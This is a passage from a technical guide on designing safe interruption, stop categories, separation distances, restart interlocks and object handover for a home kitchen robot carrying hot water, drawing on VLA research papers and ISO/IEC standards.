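Here $a_{\text{new}}^k$ is the $k$-th movement in the chunk under the new instruction, and $a_h^k$ is the same movement under the instruction for an interfering task $h$. The distance $d_h$ is the gripper's average distance to several of the nearest positions in recorded demonstrations of task $h$. A task counts as interfering only if $d_h$ is below a threshold, and the correction grows as the gripper gets closer to that task's usual path. The constant $\lambda$ sets the correction's overall strength.

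Suppose the arm is reaching to the right for a mug when someone asks for the colander on the left. The policy would move the arm 10 mm to the right under the old instruction, and still moves it 2 mm to the right under the new one. Subtracting the old movement from the new gives a difference of 8 mm to the left. If $\lambda/d_h$ is 0.5, the correction is 4 mm to the left, so the arm moves 2 mm to the left, towards the colander.

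The table shows how often π0.5 completed the new task in LIBERO-Goal-Switch when the instruction changed at different steps. The middle row shows results for a version of π0.5 that DERAIL trained with part of the ReSteer method, described below.

| Version of π0.5 | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unchanged** | 90.0% | 73.3% | 52.2% | 34.4% |
| **Trained on ReSteer's bridging movements** | 93.3% | 82.2% | 62.2% | 38.9% |
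| **With CAS** | 96.7% | 85.6% | 62.2% | 44.4% |

CAS helped much more in the blocks scene, where it raised π0.5's success rate from 5.8% to 54.6% for moderately late switches. In trials on a real arm, the instruction changed from picking up a blue block to picking up a red one, or the reverse. When the change came after 20 steps, π0 succeeded in 14 of 40 trials without CAS and 28 of 40 with it. When it came after 30 steps, the figures were 8 and 24. CAS runs the policy extra times, which made each computation take about one and a half times as long.

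Two features limit the use of CAS in a home. It needs a list of the tasks that might interfere, with recorded demonstrations of each, and nobody can list everything a household will ask for. A simpler version uses only the instruction the robot has just abandoned, which is always available. In one test with π0, this version raised success from 6.7% to 35.4%, compared with 45.4% for the full method. CAS also leaves the gripper command uncorrected, so it would not stop the policy from opening the gripper while it holds a jug.

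ReSteer changes the policy instead. Chen, Tian and colleagues look for states in which the instruction has little influence on the robot's movement. From those states they generate short bridging movements to the matching stage of the new task. For example, an arm about to grasp one object moves to a point where it is about to grasp another. They train the policy on these movements and then, in simulation, on its own successful switches.

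The paper reports success in 73% of switches on a real arm in a mock kitchen, compared with 33% for a policy fine-tuned on ordinary demonstrations and 7% for the policy as supplied. Its breakdown of five switches averages 84%, 40% and 24% respectively, so the ranking is clear but the size of the gain is uncertain.

DERAIL also compares ReSteer with training on successful CAS runs. For late switches, at step 60, π0.5 succeeded in 37.8% of runs after two rounds of CAS training, 30.0% after the full ReSteer method and 17.8% with neither. The ReSteer result comes from a competing team, which ran the method from its public code.

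The kitchen robot can largely avoid the problem. Once its gripper is empty, an ordinary motion planner can return the arm to its usual starting posture before the policy receives the new instruction. This takes a few seconds and requires a clear path for the arm. SwitchVLA includes a learned version of this step, and it succeeded on 93.5% of early switches, about the same as its 93.0% on single tasks.

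### Policies that decline a task but finish it midway

A maker may train a policy to decline certain tasks, such as turning on a stove. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, tested whether such training still works once the task is under way. In simulation, the original OpenVLA-OFT policy began a forbidden task. The retrained policy then took over, either ten steps after the gripper first started to close or halfway between that point and completion.

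One form of training taught the policy to return the arm to its home position. From a normal start, the retrained policy never completed any of the three forbidden tasks in LIBERO-Goal. When it took over partway through a task, it turned on the stove in 97.5% of early takeovers and all later ones. It never finished putting a wine bottle on a rack after taking over, but 65% of later takeovers in that task involved a physical incident, such as dropping the bottle. A test that counted only completed tasks would have scored those runs as successes.

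The alternative that Liu and colleagues propose, State-Aware Fallback Imitation (SAFI), teaches the policy to hold. They take recordings of the forbidden task, keep the images and the instruction, and replace each chunk of movements with this one:

$$\bar{A}_{k,j} = \begin{cases} h_j & \text{for the arm } (j < d) \\ A_{1,d} & \text{for the gripper } (j = d) \end{cases}$$

In this formula, $k$ counts the movements in the chunk and $j$ counts the $d$ components of each movement. The value $h_j$ is the command for no movement. The gripper repeats $A_{1,d}$, its first command in the original chunk, so a closed gripper stays closed. The policy trains on these holds together with unchanged demonstrations of the permitted tasks, with equal weight on each:

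$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{hold}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{permitted}}$$

Across three sets of LIBERO tasks, the completion rate for the forbidden task after takeover fell from 99.7% to 1.3%, and no incidents were recorded. The researchers also removed or changed parts of the training on two of the sets. Each cell below gives the result for the set that varies where objects are, then for the set that varies which object to pick up.

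| Training | Forbidden task completed after takeover | Permitted tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| **None (original policy)** | 100% / 100% | 99.2% / 94.2% |
| **Permitted tasks only** | 99.7% / 100% | 98.3% / 96.7% |
| **Holds only** | 0% / 0.3% | 0% / 0% |
| **Permitted tasks, plus holds from before the gripper closes** | 100% / 98.7% | 98.9% / 93.1% |
| **Permitted tasks, plus the same number of holds from the whole task** | 0.6% / 0.6% | 98.1% / 93.6% |
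| **Full SAFI** | 3.4% / 0.3% | 96.9% / 93.1% |

The fourth and fifth rows matter most for a maker. The policy learned almost nothing about stopping later in a task from holds at the start, while the same number of holds spread over the whole task worked very well. This may partly explain why the "remain still" training in *DERAIL* failed, since all its examples had an open gripper. But SAFI's training also has a different purpose. It attaches the hold to the instruction for one forbidden task, so the policy learns to refuse that task rather than to obey "stop" during any task.

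The absence of incidents partly reflects the choice of tasks. Before training, Liu and colleagues checked that a simple scripted hold would prevent completion without causing an incident, and they used only tasks that passed. They note that an unstable object, or contact already under way, may call for a controlled movement instead. A jug held above a toddler would fail this check, as would a jug already pouring. The experiments used one policy, one training run per task, and no real robot.

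The learned hold can weaken over time, too. Doubling the observation period from 220 to 440 steps for one group of tasks raised completions from 6.9% to 9.4%. All the completions came from one task, in which the share of runs with the gripper still touching the bowl fell from 72.5% to 32.5%. The scripted hold did better throughout, letting the held object move an average of 0.6 to 2.4 cm, depending on the test, compared with 1.5 to 4.8 cm for SAFI. A maker should therefore use ordinary control software for the hold wherever something outside the policy can trigger it. SAFI is worth adding as a second layer in case no outside trigger comes.

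### When a camera fails partway through

A fault can also interrupt a task. In *Learning to Act Under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cut off cameras in 900 simulated kitchen scenes. They counted only scenes the policy had been able to complete with all its cameras working, and made the cut after 30%, 45% or 60% of the time it had needed to do so.

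GR00T N1.5 completed 16.3% of pick-and-place tasks when it lost the wrist camera at the 30% mark and 34.1% when it lost it at the 60% mark. With no cameras, it completed at most 1.0%. The researchers then trained the policy on examples with missing views and gave it predicted images in place of the missing ones, withdrawing them once checks showed that they had become unreliable. Its success rates rose to 42.3% and 67.3% in the two wrist-camera cases, and to at most 16.6% with no cameras. In the hardest wrist-camera case for π0.5, the success rate fell from 5.9% to 2.7% with the same method.

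All of these figures describe robots that carry on. The policies had no option to stop, and the scores do not separate a harmless miss from a dropped load. A rough calculation still helps with the choice. Let $p$ be the chance of success without the camera, $C$ the cost of a failed attempt and $D$ the cost of stopping. Carrying on is worthwhile only if

$$(1 - p)\,C < D$$

If an attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.673$, it is better than stopping only when failure is less than about three times as bad as stopping. That may be true when the robot is handling a sponge, but scalding someone is far more than three times as bad as a delay.

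The kitchen robot should therefore hold as soon as any camera fails while it is carrying the jug. If the remaining cameras show both the gripper and a clear surface, it can lower the jug slowly. Otherwise it should go to row 9 and call for help.

### Continuing, restarting or asking

After an interruption, the robot still has a half-finished task on record. CIRRA automatically returns to a paused step once it has completed the steps inserted ahead of it. In *HODAgent* (2026), a user interrupted a humanoid on its way to an entrance. The robot resumed only when the user asked it to continue, whereas a comparison system reached the entrance without waiting for the request.

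Whether the robot should resume an interrupted task without being asked depends on why it stopped. If it put the jug down only to fetch a colander, the person probably still wants the water, so it should resume. If someone said "stop", the robot doesn't know why and should wait to be asked. The record of the interrupted task therefore has to include why the robot stopped.

The robot also has to look at the scene again, because its record may be out of date. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* warns that the scene can change without notice, for example when someone moves an object. Some policies can adjust to such changes. In *PRTS* (2026), people repeatedly disturbed objects while a robot worked, and the policy consistently recovered and completed the task in about five trials of each kind. In one test they moved a gear out of a finished assembly, and the robot put it back. That was right in the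 test, but a person in a kitchen may have moved a jug on purpose, and a robot that kept returning it to the table would be a nuisance and possibly a danger.

The robot may need to watch for different things when it resumes. The planner in *Tripwire* rewrites its monitor after each interruption. For example, if someone is standing nearby but not in the way, the new monitor may react only if that person comes closer. In simulated kitchens with a person present, the robot avoided touching the person in 81.3% of the scored episodes when the planner rewrote the monitor and in 61.3% when it kept the first one. The planner should be able to rewrite only this monitor, which is an extra layer on top of the fixed limits. It should have no access to the limits themselves, such as the one-metre distance in row 6.

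For the jug, the maker could set these defaults, again with placeholder times:

| What the robot finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| Someone walked through its path, the jug is still in its gripper, and the path has been clear for 3 seconds | Continues |
| It set the jug down to do another task, and the jug is where it left it | Restarts the step by picking the jug up again |
| Someone said "stop" | Waits for a request, even if nothing has changed |
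| Someone has moved or emptied the jug, or the cameras and the record disagree | Asks |
| More than ten minutes have passed | Asks, because the water has cooled and the person may no longer want it |

If the robot asks and nobody answers, it leaves the jug where it is and parks.

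## Stopping, shutting down and restarting

A stop can leave a robot's motors on or off, which may determine whether a jug in its gripper stays level or tips. Elektor's *Functional Safety and its Application to Automated Industrial Cobots* quotes the three stop categories defined in IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. A category 0 stop removes power from the motors immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes the power. A category 2 stop does the same but leaves the power on.

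| Category | Power to the motors | A held jug of hot water | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | Goes off at once | May slop or tip | The control system has a fault, or the robot has exceeded a safety limit |
| **1** | Goes off once the arm is still | Stays level during the stop, then depends on the brakes and gripper | Someone presses the emergency stop |
| **2** | Stays on | Stays level while the battery lasts | Someone is in the way, or the robot is waiting |

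Universal Robots' *Glossary* says that in a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path. If the shoulder stops before the wrist, a jug the robot is carrying can tilt. Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* page warns that these stops also wear the joint brakes. A category 0 stop is still the right choice when the control software has failed, because a controlled stop depends on that software.

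The maker can't rely on a category 2 stop alone, even though it looks ideal for the jug. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* describes a design in which the system cuts the power if the arm doesn't slow down as expected during a controlled stop, so a category 2 stop can end as a category 0 stop. Whichever category the maker prefers, the kitchen robot needs brakes that clamp when the power fails and a gripper that keeps its grip without power.

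### Emergency, protective and normal stops

ISO 10218-1 classifies stops by their purpose. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button when something is going wrong. Elektor notes that ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard, rules out category 2, so the motors always end up without power. Category 0 cuts power immediately, while category 1 brings the robot to a controlled stop first. Category 1 therefore suits a robot carrying a jug better, and it is the default in Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function*.

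A protective stop begins when a sensor detects a hazard, such as a person coming too close. In the ISO definition that the OPC Foundation reproduces, the robot keeps its program logic so that it can restart more easily. Universal Robots uses a category 2 stop for this, which leaves the motors on so that a robot carrying a jug can keep it level. This kind of stop suits interruptions that happen many times a day.

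The protective stop has to be more reliable than the emergency stop. Safety engineers grade reliability in performance levels from a to e, with e the highest. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives the default in ISO 10218-2 as level c for an emergency stop and level d for a protective stop. This makes sense because the emergency stop is a backup, whereas the protective stop has to work every time someone walks up to the robot. Doosan's category 1 stop has a rated failure rate of $4.63 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, or about one failure in 2.2 million hours, which meets level d.

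The maker should keep to level d even for a light kitchen arm. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 requires only level b for Class I robots, which have an arm of at most 10 kg, a maximum force of 50 newtons and a top speed of 250 millimetres a second. But these limits describe only the arm, and a weak arm can spill hot water on someone as easily as a strong one.

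The normal stop is new in the 2025 edition. The EU's Machinery Directive already required controls for both ordinary and emergency stops, and IBF Solutions explains that the ISO standards now include a matching safety function. It should let a worker stop the robot, for example at the end of a shift, without accidentally releasing the load. It should also reduce misuse of the emergency stop. If that is the only convenient control, workers will use it for ordinary stops, cutting power to the motors even when the gripper is holding something.

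Someone in a kitchen who wants the robot out of the way before dinner will press whichever button is easiest to find. The robot therefore needs an obvious "off" button that starts an orderly shutdown, in which it puts down anything it is holding, such as a jug, before the power goes off. A spoken "stop" should trigger a category 2 stop, since the person probably wants the robot to hold still rather than switch off. Speech recognition is too unreliable to replace the red emergency-stop button.

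Stopping the robot may not stop everything it has started. Part 2 of the ISO standard has a separate clause on stopping associated equipment. A factory designer can connect a conveyor to the same stop circuit as the robot, but a home robot usually has no connection like this to a hob it has lit. The robot's call for help in row 9 should therefore list anything it has left on.

### Monitored standstill

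During monitored standstill, the motors stay on and keep the jug level. The safety controller compares each joint's position with where it stopped, and cuts the power if a joint moves too far. The kitchen robot should use this function whenever it waits with its motors on, as in rows 1, 2, 5 and 6.

In row 2, someone may take the jug from the gripper, and the arm will rise slightly as it loses the weight. The maker has to set a movement limit that allows for this, or the robot will cut its own power just as the person takes hold of the jug. The monitor should also cover the gripper, because it could open and drop the jug without any arm joint moving.

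### A worked separation distance

A protective stop only helps if it begins early enough. To find out how early, engineers add up how far the person and the robot can travel before the robot is still. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that work near people. It has three parts:

$$S = \underbrace{v_p\,(t_1 + t_2)}_{\text{person}} + \underbrace{v_r\,t_1 + b}_{\text{robot}} + \underbrace{C + E}_{\text{allowances}}$$

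Here $v_p$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot, $t_1$ is the time the system takes to react, $t_2$ is the time the robot takes to brake, and $b$ is the distance it covers while braking. $C$ allows for a hand or arm reaching past the point of detection, and $E$ allows for errors in the measured positions of the robot and the person.

Suppose a person walks towards the kitchen robot at 1.6 metres a second while the robot drives towards them at 0.5. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly for 0.3 seconds.

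- The person covers $1.6 \times 0.4 = 0.64$ m.
- The robot covers $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$ m before it starts to brake.
- It covers $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.075$ m while braking.

The total is 0.765 m before any allowances. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) used typical allowances of 0.08 m for reach and 0.02 m for each of the two position errors. Adding these gives 0.885 m, which fits within the one-metre placeholder in row 6.

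The current edition of ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, gives the same result. According to BSI's *Safety of machinery — Positioning of safeguards* (2024), that edition added a calculation for mobile machines when the person's direction of approach is unknown. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives it as

$$S = K T + D_{DS} + S_M + Z$$

where $K$ is the person's speed (1.6 m/s for walking), $T$ is the total time to stop, $D_{DS}$ is the allowance for reach, and $Z$ covers other uncertainties. $S_M$ is how far the hazard itself moves. If the robot is not accelerating when the stop begins, this is its starting speed times $T$, less the distance saved by braking:

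$$S_M = 0.5 \times 0.4 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.67 \times 0.3^2 = 0.125 \text{ m}$$

Adding the person's 0.64 m again gives 0.765 m. ISO has since moved most of ISO/TS 15066 into ISO 10218-2, where the annex on separation distance is binding.

This example illustrates the method and does not set a requirement for homes. A running child can move faster than 1.6 metres a second, and a toddler may be too low for the sensor to detect. The formula also ensures only that the robot has stopped by the time the person reaches it, so they can still walk into a stationary jug of hot water.

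Small design choices can change the distance a great deal:

| Change to the example | Distance before allowances |
|---|---|
| **None** | 0.765 m |
| **The stop has to wait 0.8 s for an action chunk to end** | 2.445 m |
| **The robot brakes over 0.6 s** | 1.32 m |
| **The robot moves at 0.1 m/s and brakes equally hard** | 0.27 m |

The second row shows why a protective stop has to bypass the VLA policy. Few kitchens have 2.4 metres to spare around a robot.

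The third row matters because braking tilts the water's surface. Stopping from 0.5 metres a second in 0.3 seconds tilts it by about 10 degrees. In a jug 10 cm across, the water rises nearly 1 cm at the front, and more if it sloshes. Braking over twice the time halves the tilt, but the robot then has to start braking more than half a metre sooner. Leaving the jug partly empty may be better.

In the last row, slow movement shortens the braking time as well as the distance the robot travels. A maker could therefore let the robot lower a jug while someone leans on the counter nearby, if the risk assessment accepts hot water that close to a person. The system in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* recalculates its stop zone every 0.1 seconds, so the zone shrinks as the robot slows. The system's safety interventions made production take 11% longer.

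Real braking is rarely even, although *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also assumes it is. The maker should therefore measure the stopping time with a full jug in the gripper. Pilz specifies using the highest of ten measurements. Hartmann and colleagues also list two new safety functions in ISO 10218-1 that limit stopping time and stopping distance. These functions can keep the robot within the values assumed in the calculation.

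### Balancing robots and sagging arms

Most robot standards assume that a robot is fixed in place or stable when it stands still, according to an IEEE report on humanoids (2025). Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that when a 150-pound (68 kg) humanoid loses power, its fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

Stopping a walking humanoid abruptly can make it less safe because, as Ding and colleagues explain, the halt can push it beyond what its balance controller can correct. If the stop signal arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to put that foot down before it can stand still. Their small humanoid took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop after receiving the signal. Including detection and communication, the worst case was about 1.1 seconds, during which a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 1.76 metres.

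Ding and colleagues also cut the robot's connection to its safety controller in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. This is encouraging, but twelve trials without a fall are too few to rule out a failure rate of around 20%. Ding and colleagues add that an interruption during handling may leave the object's state uncertain, which is a bigger problem with a jug than with the one-inch cube in their experiment.

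They tentatively compare this balanced halt to a category 1 stop. But the motors stay on while the robot stands, so the halt is closer to category 2, which an emergency stop may not use. If the robot crouched and then cut its power, the stop would fit category 1 much better. A crouch would also make any fall less violent. If a 68 kg robot's centre of mass drops 0.8 metres in a fall from standing and 0.3 metres in a fall from a crouch, the fall from standing releases about 530 joules and the fall from a crouch about 200. The robot still needs working balance control to crouch.

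Synapticon's *Safety for Humanoid Robots*, a white paper for the company's own product, proposes keeping the robot actively stable even after a power loss or a failure of its main AI, and adding "fall zones" that extend the safety area to allow for a fall. A fall zone would have to be at least as wide as the robot is tall, which makes it hard to fit into a kitchen. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, which takes part in the working group drafting ISO 25785-1, calls designing safety systems for machines that can lose stability a "unique challenge". Technical subgroups are still working on open questions between meetings.

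The kitchen robot's wheels keep it upright without power, but its arms may still sag. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218-1 now requires an industrial arm to stay in a safe position when the power fails, and explicitly covers the risks from gravity and stored energy. Brakes on the joints are the usual solution. An arm without brakes can lower itself onto a rest before a planned shutdown, but it has no time to do so when someone presses the emergency stop, so it should not carry hot water.

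Brakes can clamp the arm while it is pinning someone against the counter, so the maker has to provide a way to move the arm without power. Releasing a brake may let the arm drop, so the instructions should tell the rescuer to support the arm and take the jug first.

### An orderly shutdown

An emergency stop has to be quick, but the "off" button can start a slower sequence that leaves the kitchen safe. If the battery is failing, the robot needs a shorter version of this sequence.

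| Step | Normal shutdown | Failing battery |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Finish or pause the task** | Complete a short step, such as righting the jug after pouring; switch off anything the robot switched on | Right the jug if it is tilted and abandon the rest |
| **2. Set down** | Lower the jug onto a clear surface and check that it is standing | The same, on the nearest clear surface |
| **3. Withdraw** | Move the gripper clear, fold the arms and drive to the parking place | Move the gripper clear and stay there |
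| **4. Brake** | Apply the joint and wheel brakes and check that they hold | The same |
| **5. Power down** | Turn off the motors, then the computers | Turn off the motors and leave the radio on as long as possible |
| **6. Report** | Tell the owner where the jug is and what remains unfinished | Send the message before step 1 |

The robot should engage its brakes before cutting power to the motors, because an arm can drop if the motors release it before the brakes hold. The robot can test the brakes by gradually reducing motor torque. If the arm starts to move, the motors can stop it, and the robot should stay powered and call for help.

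The robot normally sends its shutdown report last, so that it can include how the shutdown went. If the battery is failing, the robot has to send the report first, because it may have no power left to send it later. This early report should also list anything still switched on, such as a stove, since the robot may not be able to get back to turn it off.

Row 8 starts this sequence when the remaining charge only just covers setting down, parking and a reserve. Suppose the robot uses 200 watts while moving. The table allows 30 seconds for setting down and 3 minutes for parking, so these need

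$$200 \text{ W} \times 210 \text{ s} = 42{,}000 \text{ J} \approx 12 \text{ Wh}$$

If the robot cannot find a clear surface, however, it has to hold the jug and call for help. Holding it for an hour at 60 watts uses 60 watt-hours, five times as much. The reserve should therefore depend mainly on how long help might take to arrive. These power figures are placeholders, and the maker should measure them with an old battery, because its voltage can drop suddenly when the motors draw a large current.

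### Restarting after a stop

With a restart interlock, removing the cause of a stop allows a reset but does not restart the robot. In the factory cell that Ding and colleagues built, an operator still has to acknowledge the stop on a control panel before work can resume.

The robot must not restart just because a fault has cleared, since the person who cleared it may still be within reach. Suppose a kitchen robot stops because a camera cable has worked loose. Its owner leans in and pushes the plug back, which clears the fault while their hand is still beside the arm. The control system can detect that the picture is back, but not whether the owner is ready for the arm to move.

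The same reasoning applies when power or the network comes back, or when a crashed program restarts. ISO links the restart-interlock clause in ISO 10218-1 to the EU requirement on power failures. An automatic restart can cause serious harm, as when a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

Old commands are another hazard. If the arm sagged or someone pushed it aside while the power was off, the joint controllers may still have its previous position as their target. Once the motors come back on, the arm could jump to that position. A safe restart for the kitchen robot would go as follows:

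1. A person checks the robot and clears the cause of the stop.
2. The person presses a reset button on the robot, from a position where they can see both arms.
3. The software deletes any queued movements and sets each joint's target to its present position.
4. The motors come on under monitored standstill, and the robot checks whether it is holding anything.
5. The robot waits for a new instruction.

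Row 6 seems to break this rule, because the robot continues by itself once its path has been clear for three seconds. Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine in automatic mode may restart without human intervention if this does not create a hazard. Whether an automatic restart is hazardous depends largely on the sensor. A light curtain detects a person crossing it, but not someone already on the other side, so the factory cell needs a manual reset. A sensor that detects people throughout the area around the robot gives better evidence that they have gone. The maker should allow the automatic restart only if a safety-rated sensor covers the whole area the robot is about to move through, including the floor, where a toddler might be sitting. Otherwise someone should have to tell the robot to continue.

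Ten seconds after a spoken "stop", the robot goes from row 2 to row 3 and sets down the jug. This is also a restart, and people nearby may not expect the arm to move again. The robot should first announce that it is going to put the jug down, then move slowly. If someone says "stop" again, it should go to row 9 and hold until a person resets it. After an emergency stop or unexpected contact, it should not set the jug down without a reset.

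The reset also has to be hard to perform by accident. Doosan Robotics offers a setting that lets a worker resume operation after a protective stop by pushing the arm, if the tool is inside a designated zone. This may be convenient for a trained worker beside a single machine. In a kitchen, someone squeezing past the robot could push the arm by accident. The reset should therefore be a button that has to be held down, placed out of a small child's reach.

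## Handing over objects and control

A robot can hand over an object or control of itself, and either handover goes wrong if the giver lets go before the receiver is ready.

By default, the robot should hand over a jug of hot water by putting it on the counter with the handle facing the person and telling them it is there. This is the safest method because a jug has one handle, and if the robot's gripper is on it, the person has to take hold of hot glass. The robot should offer the jug directly only if the handle is free. It still needs a rule for letting go, because someone may reach out and take the jug uninvited.

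### Approach and offer

A person may keep moving while the robot approaches. In *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a robot on 1,000 handovers between people to adjust to a moving receiver. This made handovers faster and more comfortable than when the robot planned for a receiver who stood still. However, following a moving hand means changing speed and direction, which makes water slosh, so when handing over the jug the robot should stop at a fixed spot and let the person come to it.

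The robot can also offer an object too early. In *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (2025), a robot passed items to people who were assembling and painting things. It sometimes mistook their work gestures for the start of a handover and stretched out its arm, interrupting them. An observer noticed at least one timing error with 12 of 20 participants in the second stage of the study and 15 of 20 in the third.

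Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Assist*, treat any such movement before the person is ready as an error, and they trace it to action chunks, the short sequences of movements that a policy predicts from each image. They trained policies on demonstrations in which one person steered the robot and another sat at the table as its partner. Suppose the robot is waiting with a screwdriver, and the partner puts out a hand half a second after a camera image is taken. The chunk paired with that image covers the next 1.6 seconds, so it includes half a second of waiting followed by a reach, although the image shows a partner who isn't ready. A policy trained on many such pairs may reach towards someone whose hands are still on the table. The risk grows with the number of movements the robot makes before it takes in a new image.

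Their remedy, which needs no retraining, first finds the places where the robot usually waited in the demonstrations. When the gripper is near one of these places, the system generates several candidate chunks and favours those that keep it there:

$$\pi_{\text{steered}}(a \mid c) \propto \pi(a \mid c)\, e^{\lambda r(a)}$$

Here $\pi(a \mid c)$ is the policy's original probability of chunk $a$ given $c$ (the images, instruction and joint readings). The score $r(a)$ is high if the chunk ends near the waiting place, and $\lambda$ sets the score's weight. The system also pulls the chosen movements slightly towards that place so that small errors don't add up.

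In one comparison, the robot had to hold a position just before a handover for five minutes while its partner sat still. It ran 12 movements from each chunk. Steering reduced the number of handovers it started too early from an average of seven to zero, and its drift from 99 cm to 5.9 cm. Each figure comes from only two trials, but a larger set of waiting tests showed the same pattern. Steering also slowed the robot's average response when the partner was ready, from 0.29 to 0.40 seconds.

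Xu and colleagues then asked 16 people to assemble a toy-sized radio with the robot under two settings. In the first, the robot ran 4 movements from each chunk without steering. In the second, it ran 12 with steering. The second setting was faster and needed fewer resets, and 11 people preferred it. But the robot also bumped people's hands more often in that setting, an average of 0.5 times per person compared with 0.06. Steering prevents the robot from starting early, but it does not help when the robot reacts too slowly after the handover has begun.

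The kitchen robot can avoid most false starts by disconnecting the policy while it waits, as it does when idle. A separate hand detector or a spoken request would then prompt the robot to offer the object. Steering is a useful second safeguard for tasks in which the policy must stay connected.

Training data can also teach a robot to give way. *HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports 164 hours of two-armed robot work recorded with a person present. Each operator could act only after seeing what the other had done. When a collision was close, the robot's operator pulled the arms back decisively, which made yielding the default in the data. Policies trained on these recordings did better than ones trained without a person present, especially when the person and robot worked in the same space. Pulling back sharply is a good default when the robot is holding a sponge, but with a full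 jug it could throw water over the person. With the jug, the robot should stop smoothly, keep it level and then retreat slowly.

### Detecting a grip and letting go

The simplest release rule is to open the gripper when someone pulls hard enough. *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023) tested a threshold of 3 newtons, about the weight of a 300 g object, on 68 people who had never handled the robot. Some pulled at once, and others pulled only after noticing that the gripper was still closed. A third group held the object without pulling enough, and some of them told the robot to let go. Forty-eight of the 68 people changed how they took objects during the experiment, so a robot can't learn someone's habit once and rely on it.

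If nobody pulled hard enough within 10 seconds, the robot released the object anyway. This was harmless in the experiment because the gripper had a large base that stopped the object from falling. A robot holding a jug of hot water should never release it on a timer. It should tell the person how to take the jug, for example by saying, "Hold the handle and lift when you're ready."

Even a clear upward force can mislead a robot, because someone brushing the bottom of the jug produces much the same reading as someone lifting it. Li, Shao and Hsu (2026), in *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, resolve this by having the robot move the object slightly up and down. A hand resting underneath resists only the downward movement, while a hand gripping the object resists both. They model the vertical force $f$ from the person's hand as

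$$f = \begin{cases} w_{\text{up}}\,u & \text{if the robot tries to move up } (u \ge 0) \\ w_{\text{down}}\,u & \text{if it tries to move down } (u < 0) \end{cases}$$

where $u$ is the intended speed and the two values of $w$ describe how strongly the hand resists in each direction. The robot updates its estimates of both values 200 times a second, along with their uncertainty. It lets go when it is 99% confident that the hand can supply an upward force of half the object's weight, as well as 0.5 newtons in each direction.

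Twelve blindfolded people each took 10 objects under this rule and under two simpler ones. Independent raters judged from video whether the person had a firm grip when the robot let go.

| Release rule | Firm grip at release | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Any force above 1 newton** | 67.5% | Let go at the first touch |
| **Person carries 80% of the weight (at least 0.5 newtons)** | 65.0% | Dropped light objects and kept hold of heavy ones |
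| **Up-and-down test** | 97.5% | Some people found it slow |

The 1-newton rule scored slightly higher for usability than the up-and-down test (67.9 against 63.5 out of 100), even though the robot often dropped things when using it. A maker who relied on customer ratings could therefore choose the worse rule.

A success rate of 97.5% means one failure in 40, which is too many for hot water. The method is also limited to rigid objects, and moving water would add other forces. A jug of water weighing 1.5 kg in total pulls down with about 15 newtons. The test can pass when the robot predicts that the person could support half of that, so the load on their hand may suddenly double when the gripper opens.

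The kitchen robot could therefore share the load before it lets go. Once the grip test passes, it would lower its arm by about a centimetre so that the person takes the weight without having to lift. It would open the gripper only after the person had carried at least 90% of the weight for half a second. These figures are placeholders, and the maker should test the combination with cold water.

After the gripper opens, the arm should stay still until the person's fingers are clear, then withdraw slowly the way it came. When a person hands the jug to the robot, the robot should close its gripper, take the weight, check that nothing is slipping and only then say, "I have it."

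### If the person turns away or says "stop"

The right response depends on how far the handover has got.

| Stage | The person turns away or lets go | Someone says "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| **Approaching** | Stops, keeps the jug level, asks where to put it | Stops and keeps the jug level |
| **Offering, no contact yet** | Waits 10 seconds, then draws the arm in and sets the jug down | Holds |
| **Person touching the jug** | Keeps its grip | Keeps its grip and stops the up-and-down test |
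| **Sharing the load** | Keeps its grip and takes the weight back | Keeps its grip and holds the arm still |
| **Gripper opening** | Holds still and calls for help if the jug falls | Freezes the gripper |

Freezing a half-open gripper on a "stop" command is acceptable only because the person already holds nearly all of the jug's weight. If the robot started letting go as soon as the person touched the jug, the same command could leave the jug slipping between the robot's fingers.

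If someone presses the emergency stop while the robot is handing over a jug, the gripper stays closed without power. The person receiving the jug may be unable to take it, but they can safely let go. If a new request arrives during the handover, such as one for the colander, the robot should finish the handover if the person is already touching the jug. Otherwise, it should set the jug down before starting the new task.

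### One controller at a time

Control of a home robot can pass between its own software, a person nearby and a remote operator. If two of them can move the robot at once, one may lower a jug onto the counter while the other drives the base away.

Under the single-point-of-control rule for industrial robots, while someone is driving the robot from one device, such as a handheld control panel, no other source can start it moving or take control. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 lists this rule as a safety function, along with the restart interlock and monitored standstill, so an instruction in a language model's prompt would not be enough to enforce it.

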